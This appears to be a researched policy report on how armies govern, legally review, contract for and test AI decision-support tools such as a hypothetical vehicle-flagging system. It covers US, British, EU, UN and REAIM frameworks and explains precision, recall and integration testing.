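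Whether the directive applies to the software depends on where the army puts it. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, including their functions for cueing potential targets to the operator. If the army built the vehicle-flagging tool into an armed drone, the drone's designers would have to meet the directive's standards for design and testing. The directive would not cover the same code on an analyst's screen with no connection to a weapon. A wrongly flagged vehicle could be attacked in either case, though the analyst's flag would pass through a slower chain of people first. Britain avoids this gap by basing its approval levels on risk, whatever the type of system.

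### American changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the change removed duplication. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. The armed services conduct the tests, while the office oversees those of major programmes and reports to Congress, which created it in 1983 to provide a check independent of the people developing the weapons. The testing duties in law stayed the same, but the cut left fewer people to check compliance with the manual on testing AI that the office had published in December 2024.

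On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum ordering the department, by then renamed the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. Agent Network, one of the memorandum's seven leading projects, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. Courtney quotes Hegseth as writing in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so a commander who keeps an unproven tool out of an exercise could lose funding for that exercise.

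Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney reports that the armed services routinely need three to six months, or longer, to authorise software on their networks. That process is mainly about security, and shortening it to a month would leave even less time to test whether a new language model summarises intelligence reports as accurately as the old one. But a slower process may leave troops using a six-month-old model that is clearly worse than those on public sale. The deadline is the same for a model that drafts routine letters and one that helps to rank targets.

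A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow adoption. The ethical principles, Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are department policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. The memorandum also required officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. Those terms remove the supplier's own restrictions, which would otherwise be a further check.

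Congress added duties that the board cannot waive. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must cover the whole lifecycle, including threats such as tampering with a model or planting hidden instructions in its input. Section 1533, which is more relevant to whether decision support works, required the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. The team must develop a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

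If the team does this well, it could fix a problem that Courtney describes among the American services. Each service decides for itself how much evidence an assurance case needs, including sample sizes and statistical methods. If the Air Force certifies software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy doesn't even have to read the evidence before adapting the software for ship turbines. A common framework could let one service build on another's tests. Courtney doubts that the memorandum or the act is enough alone, because both set deadlines from the top without guidance for program managers on how to meet them.

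The January memorandum did not repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09. Two months earlier, the American delegation at the United Nations had cited both with pride as the first policies of their kind in any military. Federal law still requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full production, but a small software tool like the brigade's would fall well below the threshold for a major programme. If an American brigade owned the tool, the firmest AI-specific duties would come from the 2026 act and would concern security and model assessment. No American rule sets out a tiered approval process for decision support like the one in JSP 936.

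### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap for European armies, because Article 2 exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The exemption depends on the use. If a border police force used the vehicle-flagging tool to look for smugglers, the act would apply, and the police might have to meet its requirements for high-risk systems, depending on the task.

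EU legislators justified the exemption partly by arguing that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law governs the attack itself, but no treaty deals specifically with decision-support software, and governments have only recently begun to discuss whether they want common rules for it.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly took up military AI in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the secretary-general to report on governments' views. A second resolution, 80/58, followed on 1 December 2025, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. General Assembly resolutions like these are recommendations to states. The practical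 work under 80/58 fell to UN staff, who had to organise the meeting and write a factual summary, at an estimated cost of about $78,000.

Even this modest step divided the major powers. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports a committee vote of 166 to five, with five abstentions. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

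*First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) records the governments' reasons. The American delegate feared a "global governance regime" with central control over American troops, and called any attempt to decide AI's future at the UN a violation of sovereignty. Russia objected that "responsible use" was a Western concept unknown to humanitarian law, and that the sponsors exaggerated the risks, since AI could reduce errors in weapons. India voted in favour but abstained on the paragraphs mentioning human rights law, because it holds that humanitarian law alone governs armed conflict. Mexico also voted in favour, but complained that states had never agreed on what "responsible" meant and that the sponsors had resisted clear references to human control.

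China voted for the resolution, attended the Geneva exchanges and supported a new UN process, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The article predicts that China will still be wary of limits on its own military advantages. In Geneva, China accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges held from 15 to 17 June 2026. Speakers directly discussed decision-support systems, including Maven's role in the war with Iran. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. The participants did not reach consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

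Most of the states present wanted a permanent UN process, and many favored a working group open to all members. Some suggested that it focus on narrower subjects, such as how to design responsible systems, which might be the most useful approach for decision support. Governments that will never agree on a ban could still compare how they test software and adopt a shared format for test reports without giving up any weapons.

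Just Security notes that many states wanted to know the outcome of the separate talks on autonomous weapons before starting anything new. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that those talks reached their deadline in November 2026 with an agreement, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028. A regulation for autonomous weapons would probably not cover the vehicle-flagging tool, for the same reason that Directive 3000.09 does not.

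### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest among international texts to a lifecycle standard for decision support. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It expressly includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states agree to give military AI well-defined uses and to test it rigorously within those uses across its lifecycle. If a system keeps learning after fielding, they should monitor it to check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. Finally, they should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

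A project office could turn most of this into requirements. The promise to train users against automation bias is more specific than anything in NATO's six principles. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties. Its main value was in getting governments to compare their practices, and that value has faded. The promises still stand, but Just Security reports that the United States, which convened the group, has suspended its work on the declaration despite considerable support among like-minded states.

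### REAIM and the Global Commission

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023. Governments, companies and researchers attend, and each summit has produced a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, traces the falling support. More than 50 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action". More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

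In September 2025, between the second and third summits, the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that grew out of the summit process, published *Responsible by Design*. The title refers to the idea that armies should build legal and human limits into a system from the start instead of adding them to a finished product. According to RSIS's summary, the report's three guiding principles are that international law applies, that armed forces should design, develop and test military AI through systematic, structured processes across the entire lifecycle, and that the people who develop and use it need support to exercise "informed human agency".

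The second and third principles depend on each other. A structured process for the vehicle-flagging tool might specify five rounds of testing, from clean laboratory images to a winter exercise. If the analysts who accept or reject flags never see the results, they won't know that the tool confuses snow-covered lorries with armoured vehicles, and they can't make informed decisions. They need the results in a form they can use in the time they have. The principles are general, so an army would still have to choose the number of tests and the pass marks.

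The commission also made five recommendations. Two fit easily into a national ministry's work: anchoring military AI in ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the lifecycle. The other three are a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help states build their capabilities.

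The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", broadly adopts the commission's three principles, including structured design, development and testing across the lifecycle. RSIS found that it includes only the two national recommendations, leaving out the nuclear agreement, the permanent forum and the expert network. States were evidently more willing to promise good domestic procedures than to create an international body that might question them about those procedures.

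Of the 85 states that attended the summit, 35 endorsed the document there. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan. The United States, China and India are not on it. Eight of NATO's 32 members are absent, including the United States and four states that border Russia (Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), although all eight are party to NATO's own principles on reliability and testing.

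RSIS links the weaker support to a loss of momentum after the summit was delayed, poor relations between Washington and Beijing, and new tensions between the United States and Europe. The sovereignty argument the United States made at the UN explains little here, because REAIM is not a UN process and the American delegate had told the committee that his country welcomed discussion outside the UN. China declined the last two REAIM documents and supported resolution 80/58, which is at least consistent with a preference for the UN. India has also been selective, backing the UN resolution but staying off the Spanish list.

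Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. RSIS argues that another outcome document would add little and that states should work on ways to implement guardrails. The effect of the existing documents depends on the rules each government already has. A British project office gains almost nothing from "Pathways to Action", because JSP 936 already requires it to test across the lifecycle and name the people responsible. In a country without such rules, endorsing the document gives officials grounds to ask for them, but a project office has no new duty until its ministry orders it.

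## Before anything is built: the use, the legal review and the requirements

An army settles much of a system's later behaviour before anyone writes code, whatever rules its ministry has adopted. Dorsey and colleagues note that this is when organisations choose the system's goals, its intended uses, the risk they will accept and how people and the machine will divide the work. For the vehicle-flagging tool, these choices largely determine how many mistakes reach the analyst and how long she has to catch each one. The army can revisit them later, but it may then have to pay for a redesign.

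### Deciding whether to use AI, and for what

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is the most detailed public guide to these choices. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark wrote the toolkit with 49 participants from many disciplines. Its goal is to preserve "human agency", meaning people's ability to understand what a system will do, deliberate in time and act in a way that affects its use. Some participants remarked that this definition seems to describe the moment of use, but most of their own suggestions concerned the early stages of the lifecycle.

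The toolkit follows the nine stages of *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, from the standards association of IEEE, a large engineering body. The first stage is "before system development", when officials can still decide not to have the system. Research, procurement and testing come next, then training, political considerations, operational command and tactical use, and finally review, reuse or retirement. The stages can overlap. Shanahan's *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* urges the Pentagon to adopt the same nine stages.

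Officials should start by asking whether the task suits AI. The toolkit's participants recommend identifying unsuitable uses and considering whether routine use would erode people's skills. The brigade's analysts now search every image themselves. Once the tool does the searching, they will look mainly at what it flags, and recruits may never learn to spot a camouflaged vehicle unaided. The brigade could reduce this risk by having analysts work without the tool one day in ten, or hire more analysts instead of buying the tool.

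If the army goes ahead, it sets operating limits. The toolkit's participants would record these in the document that describes how the force will use the system. For the vehicle tool, the limits might be open farmland, daylight, two named cameras and trained analysts. Officials should also decide how long the brigade may use the tool before someone tests it again.

Somebody then has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. Suppose that 240 military vehicles appear in a day's images. At one setting, the tool raises its usual 200 flags, of which 20 are wrong, so it finds 180 vehicles and misses 60. At a stricter setting, it raises 150 flags and only six are wrong, but it misses 96 vehicles. An engineer can measure the errors at both settings but has no authority to choose between them. Missing a rocket launcher may get the brigade's own soldiers killed, and a wrong flag may get civilians killed.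 The toolkit treats accepting risk as a political choice, and in Britain the level of risk determines who must approve the project.

### Which decisions stay with people, and who answers

The toolkit's participants want more human intervention where the risk is higher. They suggest cross-checking outputs, limiting the overall speed of decisions and giving people a way to override the system. For the vehicle tool, planners might leave the analyst to judge whether a vehicle is military and the commander to judge whether an attack would be lawful.

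Analysts need time to judge each flag, and planners can write that time into the requirements. If a careful check takes three minutes, 200 flags take ten hours. Two analysts can share that work, but one analyst on an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes per flag and no breaks. If the requirements set a limit of 100 flags per analyst per shift, a brigade that halved its team would openly breach them, and someone would have to approve the breach. The toolkit warns against designs that nudge users towards an answer, so the "accept" button on the analyst's screen should be no larger than the "reject" button.

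The toolkit also names the people each stage mainly concerns. The last column of the table adds something a named person could sign for in the case of the vehicle tool.

| Stage | People mainly concerned | What a named person could sign for |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Political and strategic decision-makers | The decision to use AI, the operating limits and the accepted error rates |
| Research and development | Designers, researchers and developers | A record of where the training images came from and what they leave out |
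| Procurement | Procurement officials | A contract that lets the army test, monitor and replace the tool |
| Testing | Engineers, computer scientists, and legal and ethical advisers | Results for each declared condition, including the failures |
| Education and training | Officials who design and run military training | Evidence that analysts can recognise the tool's typical mistakes |

The argument for holding people accountable for early decisions is that they had the power to prevent later errors. After a wrongful attack, investigators can easily identify the analyst who accepted the tool's flag. But an official may have made that mistake much more likely by approving the tool for use in towns despite poor test results there. If only the analyst is held accountable, officials have little reason to read the test results.

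If an attack later causes harm, an official who made an early decision about the system should answer only for ignoring a weakness that was known at the time, and the commander should still answer for the attack. The official's responsibility should be this narrow because years may separate the decision from the harm, and the official could not have foreseen that particular attack. Dozens of people may also have contributed, and a commander might blame them to escape his own responsibility. In practice, holding the official responsible depends on a record made at the time of the decision.

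### Legal review and Article 36

A lawyer should join the project while officials are still deciding what the system will be used for. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from the "study" of a weapon through its development, acquisition and adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states are party to the protocol but that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but do review weapons. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has done so as a matter of policy since 1974.

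Whether Article 36 covers the vehicle tool depends mainly on the phrase "means of warfare", which the protocol's drafters did not define. Lawyers once tended to equate it with weapons. Buchan uses a broader modern definition that also includes equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. In his view, two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, are means of warfare because they help people choose targets, even though people make the final decisions. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as military targets. By the same reasoning, the vehicle tool needs a review, but software that only maps terrain does not.

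American practice supports a narrower reading. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the vehicle tool would probably fall outside its reviews unless the army built it into a weapon. A practical argument for a narrow rule is that weather forecasts, radio networks and much other software eventually affect an attack, and few states have enough lawyers to review all of it. A defender of the narrow reading could also argue that software on a screen breaks no law, because the commander can ignore it.

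A review is useful even though the commander is free to ignore the tool, because reviewers can impose conditions as well as bans. A tool that is reliable on farmland but misleading in towns, for example, needs a condition on where it is used. Klonowska reached a similar result by a different argument, concluding that decision-support systems are at least "methods" of warfare, which also require review. For tools that nominate targets, the broad reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because a wrongly flagged target is dangerous wherever the software runs.

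### What a state can do if the duty does not apply

A state that rejects the broad reading, or has not joined the protocol, still has grounds for a review. The ICRC derives a duty to review new weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that states must check systems before fielding them, but he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. In his view, it does not cover the study and development of a system, and it concerns only humanitarian law.

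A state can also review more than the law requires. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recommend a functional approach, in which the state looks at what a system does and checks whether international law regulates that function. The vehicle tool helps to distinguish military from civilian objects, so it would get a review. A program that orders spare parts would probably not need one. Experts on cyber operations have had similar trouble defining a "cyber weapon". According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, they proposed "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews" to get round this problem, and states could extend the same idea to AI.

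At the first review there is nothing to test yet, but the lawyer can list the conditions she expects to impose and the evidence she will need before approving the finished tool. This list saves money. Article 36 binds states, not companies, so without the list a supplier may spend years on a design that the army cannot lawfully use.

AI also makes the later review harder. Buchan warns that when nobody can explain a model's outputs, a good test record could be "more luck than judgement". For instance, the vehicle tool might pass its tests by recognising tanks partly from the mud around them, then mistake a tractor in the same field for a tank. An enemy could also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. If technical experts cannot settle such doubts, Buchan would have the reviewer restrict the system to stable surroundings, require direct human control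 or refuse approval. The lawyer might approve the vehicle tool for farmland in daylight, provided that a second image confirms each flag before an attack. Outsiders would probably never see her reasoning, because states usually keep these reviews secret.

### When a changed system needs a new review

States and lawyers disagree about how large a change must be to require a new review. Buchan argues that only a material change does. Modifying defensive cyber software so that it can attack an enemy's network would require one, for example, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. A Belgian officer whose views the ICRC reports would also review existing weapons when a modification alters their function. In *UK weapon reviews* (2016), the Ministry of Defence sets a lower threshold and promises further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review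 autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan also argues that a state should repeat a review when its legal obligations change.

Under almost any of these tests, the army would need a new review if the supplier taught the vehicle tool to identify people, but not for a new colour on the map. Retraining is harder to classify because the function stays the same while the mistakes change. Suppose the lawyer approved the tool on evidence that one flag in ten was wrong. After retraining on winter images, one flag in twelve is wrong overall, but near villages the figure has risen to one in four. A test based only on function would require no new review, although the lawyer's evidence no longer describes the tool.

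The army could solve this by writing the lawyer's figures for each condition into the approval. Testers would check every retrained version against those figures and send it back to her only if a result fell outside them, so she would not have to review routine updates.

Another difficulty is that testing a model can take longer than building its successor, as Wood and Hamilton point out. If tests take six weeks and the supplier retrains the tool every four weeks, the approved version is always out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that adoption is already outpacing the testing that lawful use depends on.

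Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, for the companies to consult as they wish. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end. This should catch some expensive mistakes early, and companies may speak more openly to an adviser than to an inspector. But a company can ignore an adviser, so the army still needs a reviewer with the power to reject a tool. That reviewer should not have helped design it.

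### What American guidance requires in writing

A condition set by a lawyer has little effect unless a project office turns it into documents that engineers and suppliers work from. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well American guidance helps offices do this. They reviewed the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and the related rules on testing, security, data and responsible AI. Their study covers the planning phase, when an office writes its strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting a system.

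Two notional programs illustrate this phase. One, "Targeting AI", combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where connections are poor. The other is conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes for planners to review. Both programs follow the same process, so a weakness that affects only the targeting program is probably related to AI.

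Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Guidance is explicit if a document gives a direct instruction, such as an assigned role, a required item of content or a trigger for a decision. It is partial if it is relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently, and absent if there is nothing meaningful on the concern. The table gives the ratings for the targeting program.

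| Concern | Rating | What the guidance provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Protection of data and early planning of rights | Minimum content on data origins, labelling quality, dataset versions and data for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy, with supplementary advice on AI | Full inclusion of the AI advice in the core instructions |
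| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Strong rules on security and supply chains | A record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Support for monitoring and controlled updates | Criteria for detecting drift, and triggers for retraining and renewed authorisation |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability, intended use and human control | A required oversight plan, a review gate and standard criteria for decisions |

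None of the five concerns received an overall rating of "absent". Lugo and Davis found existing guidance generally sufficient on all five for the flight planner, because the planner's data have established owners and the same inputs give the same route.

The missing gates and triggers matter most for real-time override. The pathway's core instruction does not require an office to verify, before development starts, that the operator will be able to override the system. The guidance also doesn't set a performance level below which an office must act. Lugo and Davis fear that offices will therefore treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update. For example, a supplier could describe a new version of the vehicle tool as a minor improvement, and the brigade might install it without testing it near villages.

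The "explicit" rating for testing depends on supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office, and a project office that overlooked this advice might test the tool as if it were conventional software. The rating also describes only written instructions, so it is not evidence that anyone tests well.

The study has other limits. One author did all the coding, and nobody tested whether a second analyst would give the same ratings. The programs are invented, and a skilled office might fill every gap on its own initiative. Lugo and Davis collected their documents in November 2025, before Congress ordered the department-wide framework for assessing AI models, which could supply some of what they found missing. Their finding about triggers is probably the most reliable, since anyone can check whether a document contains one.

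Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, in which offices would write a data annex and define in advance what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorisation. Until the Pentagon creates such a branch, an office can put many of these requirements into its contracts.

### Turning principles into contract terms

Project offices can draw on existing guidance when drafting these terms. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of an American toolkit for responsible AI, lists questions for buyers about usage rights, access for auditors and proprietary data formats. Buyers should also agree with the supplier on who is responsible if the system goes wrong. Lugo and Davis point to an April 2025 White House budget office memorandum that covers independent evaluation, rollback and performance standards for new versions.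 The memorandum is general guidance for federal agencies, so a military buyer is safer writing the terms into its own contract.

For the vehicle tool, the terms might look like this.

| Subject | What the contract could require | What the army gains |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | The source, date and place of every training image, and who labelled it | It can see, for example, that few images show tractors or snow |
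| Version records | A number for each release, tied to its exact data, model and settings | An investigator can reconstruct the version that raised a disputed flag |
| Access for testers | Permission for army and independent testers to run any version on images the supplier has never seen | The supplier cannot tune the tool to the test |
| Logs | A record of each image, score and analyst's decision, which the army owns | It can count errors and see how quickly analysts accept flags |
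| Updates | Army approval for each version, with no rise of more than three percentage points in wrong flags in any declared condition | A better average cannot hide a failure in one kind of terrain |
| Rollback | The last approved version restored within four hours | The brigade need not keep using a faulty update |
| Exit | The right to keep the logs and labelled images and hire another supplier | The army can replace the supplier without starting again |

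Numerical limits in a contract can be fairly enforced only with enough testing. If the true share of wrong flags is 10 per cent and testers check 1,000 flags, the measured share will usually be within about two points of the true one. With 100 flags, the margin grows to about six points, so an army that tested only 100 flags in each condition could not fairly enforce a three-point limit.

Suppliers may resist these terms, particularly if they regard their training data as a trade secret. Goussac and Liivoja found that contractual and proprietary issues already make it harder to share information for legal reviews. If a supplier will not reveal its data, the army can still test how the model behaves, but it should approve narrower operating limits because it knows less about where the model might fail. The AutoPractices participants recommend keeping several suppliers where resources allow,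 so that one company's priorities do not displace the army's.

Using these rights also costs money. An army may be entitled to inspect every version but have nobody qualified to do it. The American checklist therefore includes budgeting for monitoring, retraining, audits and eventual withdrawal. These items are easy to cut when a project runs over budget, but without them most of the terms in the table would have little effect.

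### The people who connect the model to the army

The company that trains a model may not be the one that connects it to the army's cameras, maps and screens. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls the people who make these connections integrators. Integrators also have to explain the users' needs to developers and the model's limits to users.

An integrator can introduce an error even when the model and the analyst both perform as expected. Suppose the supplier tested the vehicle tool on images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a seven-metre lorry is about 23 pixels long. To send images over the brigade's slow radio link, the integrator reduces their resolution until each pixel covers 60 centimetres, and the lorry is only about 12 pixels long. The supplier's test results no longer apply, although nobody has changed the model. The army should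 test the complete system, with its real radio link and analysts, and name the person responsible for the connection.

Müller and colleagues write about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but much of their argument also applies to targeting. They use wartime codes to show how a sound tool can fail when it is poorly integrated. In 1942, Japanese forces repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers identify the island as the next target. Better training and procedures might have prevented this without changing the code's mathematics.

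Integrators may also lack the authority to raise a problem. Many are temporary contractors, and Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users can overrule or dismiss them, so they may keep quiet about risks. The article recommends treating integration as a safety-critical job, with compulsory induction training, minimum standards and organised discussions with users that continue after installation. The proposals are plausible, but the evidence is mainly historical examples and general research on organisations, and it doesn't compare projects that followed the proposals with projects that didn't.

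For the vehicle tool, the integrator would need the right to refuse release and to contact the project owner directly. A brigade commander who wants the tool in time for an exercise has a reason to overrule a contractor's doubts about image quality, so the power to overrule should belong to someone outside the brigade.

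## Testing a system before it is fielded

Once the supplier delivers the vehicle-flagging tool, the army has to find out whether it meets the contract and whether it helps analysts in the conditions they will face. Armed forces traditionally test systems in two steps. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its technical specification and fix what fails. In operational testing, ordinary troops then try it. An aircraft that fails the second step goes back to the first. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, this sequence worked well for most weapons for 70 years. It fails for AI because developers have to keep retraining a model and each new version needs testing.

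The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out how American test teams should adapt their methods to AI. Its advice is not binding, and it leaves most of generative AI to later editions. The department assumes that many AI components cannot be tested comprehensively. Engineers can test an aircraft at a few speeds and infer how it will fly at the speeds in between, because they know from physics where to expect sudden changes, such as near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where an image model will suddenly fail. Test teams therefore gather evidence from four overlapping kinds of test, which cover the model, the integrated system, its operators and realistic missions.

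### The data and the model

Testing begins with the data, before the model is finished. Developers usually set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their labelled images for tests, and the army should keep some of these where the supplier cannot see them. Testers check whether the labels are right, whether an enemy could have tampered with the images, and whether they cover the terrain, weather and vehicles in the declared operating limits. They also check whether any subject appears too often. A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes may detect them in pictures that contain none, a fault known as "giraffing". A tool trained mainly on images of tank ranges might detect tanks in farmyards for the same reason.

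If the test images come from the same drone flights as the training images, a high score shows only that the tool can recognise familiar fields. If they come from another continent, the tool may fail, but that would be weak evidence of how it would perform in the brigade's own area. The Department of Defense notes that how to measure the similarity between test and training images is still a research topic, so the choice of test images depends partly on expert judgement.

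The test team then runs the model on the reserved images and counts its errors in each condition. The team can also brighten or rotate an image slightly and check that the model's answer stays the same, which works even when nobody knows what the vehicle is. These tests are easy to repeat and show whether the model has learned its task, but they leave out the real camera, the radio link and the analyst. Their results can also be badly misleading if the team chooses the wrong score.

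### Why a high accuracy score hides wrong flags

Suppose the supplier delivers a better model than the planners assumed. It finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others. The brigade uses it to search an area containing 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military targets.

| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
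| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags, or about 32 per cent, are right. The 2 per cent error rate is small, but it applies to 99 times as many vehicles as the 95 per cent success rate.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98 per cent here because the tool correctly ignored 9,702 civilian vehicles. A program that never flagged anything would correctly ignore all 9,900 civilian vehicles and score 99 per cent. The Department of Defense illustrates the same problem with a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent. The department advises testers to also look at precision, the share of flags that are right (32 per cent), and recall, the share of military vehicles that the tool finds (95 per cent).

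A tool's precision depends on where it is used, because the share of vehicles that are military varies. Near a front line, 1,600 of the 10,000 vehicles might be military. The same tool would then raise 1,688 flags, of which 1,520, or 90 per cent, would be right. That would just meet the army's requirement of no more than one wrong flag in ten, which the tool misses by a wide margin in the quieter area. Test sets can overstate precision for the same reason. Military vehicles are rare, so a test team may add extra ones to get enough examples. If half the vehicles in the set were military, the tool's precision would be 98 per cent. The army should recalculate precision for the mix of traffic it expects.

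Developers often combine precision and recall into a single average called the F1 score. Suppose a second tool finds only 32 of the 100 military vehicles but raises just two false alarms. Both tools have an F1 score of about 0.48, yet a brigade under rocket fire might want the first, while a brigade beside a refugee route would be much safer with the second. The department therefore wants testers to check that the developers' score reflects what commanders need. In its example, a supplier whose pay depends on detecting chemical attacks could build a detector that raises too many false alarms to be usable.

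### The integrated system

Testers next connect the model to the cameras, radio link and map display, one step at a time. The Department of Defense recommends starting this work only when the rest of the system is stable and the model has completed its own tests. The team then has a fair idea of where to look if something new goes wrong.

This stage would reveal the problem with the integrator's shrunken images from the planning phase, because recall might fall from 95 to 80 per cent once the images had passed through the radio link. It also reveals faults in how the parts work together. For example, if a drone flies at 30 metres a second and the software matches each image with a position recorded five seconds later, the marker will be 150 metres from the lorry, even though the model identifies the lorry correctly and the map works.

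Integration tests usually take place with clean equipment and cooperative engineers. The department gives a dirty camera lens as an example of a small change that can make a model less effective. Fixing such a weakness may mean retraining the model and then repeating the earlier tests.

### Operators using the system

A test with operators should establish whether analysts do better with the tool than without it. The Department of Defense lists 13 human factors to examine, including workload, knowledge of the system's limits, and whether users' trust matches its performance. The department wants training tested on people like the eventual users, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

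In a trial of the vehicle tool, analysts might review the 293 flags and reject 178 of the 198 wrong ones, along with five of the 95 right ones by mistake. The targeting cell would then receive 110 flags, of which 90, or 82 per cent, were right. Another group could search the same images unaided, find 70 military vehicles and pass on 15 civilian ones. A commander could then weigh the 20 extra targets found with the tool against the five extra errors. The result holds only for the workload in the trial. If busier analysts rejected just half of the wrong flags, most of the flags that reached the cell would be wrong.

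Operators can also reject the behaviours that impressed a system's developers. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved its dogfighting AI from a simulator to a real aircraft. The program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but in the air the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the novel behaviours that had excited its developers. Josh Wallin of the think tank CNAS, who told the story, concluded that developers should involve operators long before operational testing.

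### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published results from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, held in 2025, human staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times faster, but not all of those plans would have worked. The errors were subtle. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives the example of choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, which a hurried officer could easily miss. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

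The U.S. Air Force described the software's accuracy as "on par" with human performance. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. The higher figure is a forecast until someone tests the adjusted software on new problems. At 70 per cent, someone would have to find the 90 invalid solutions in every 300.

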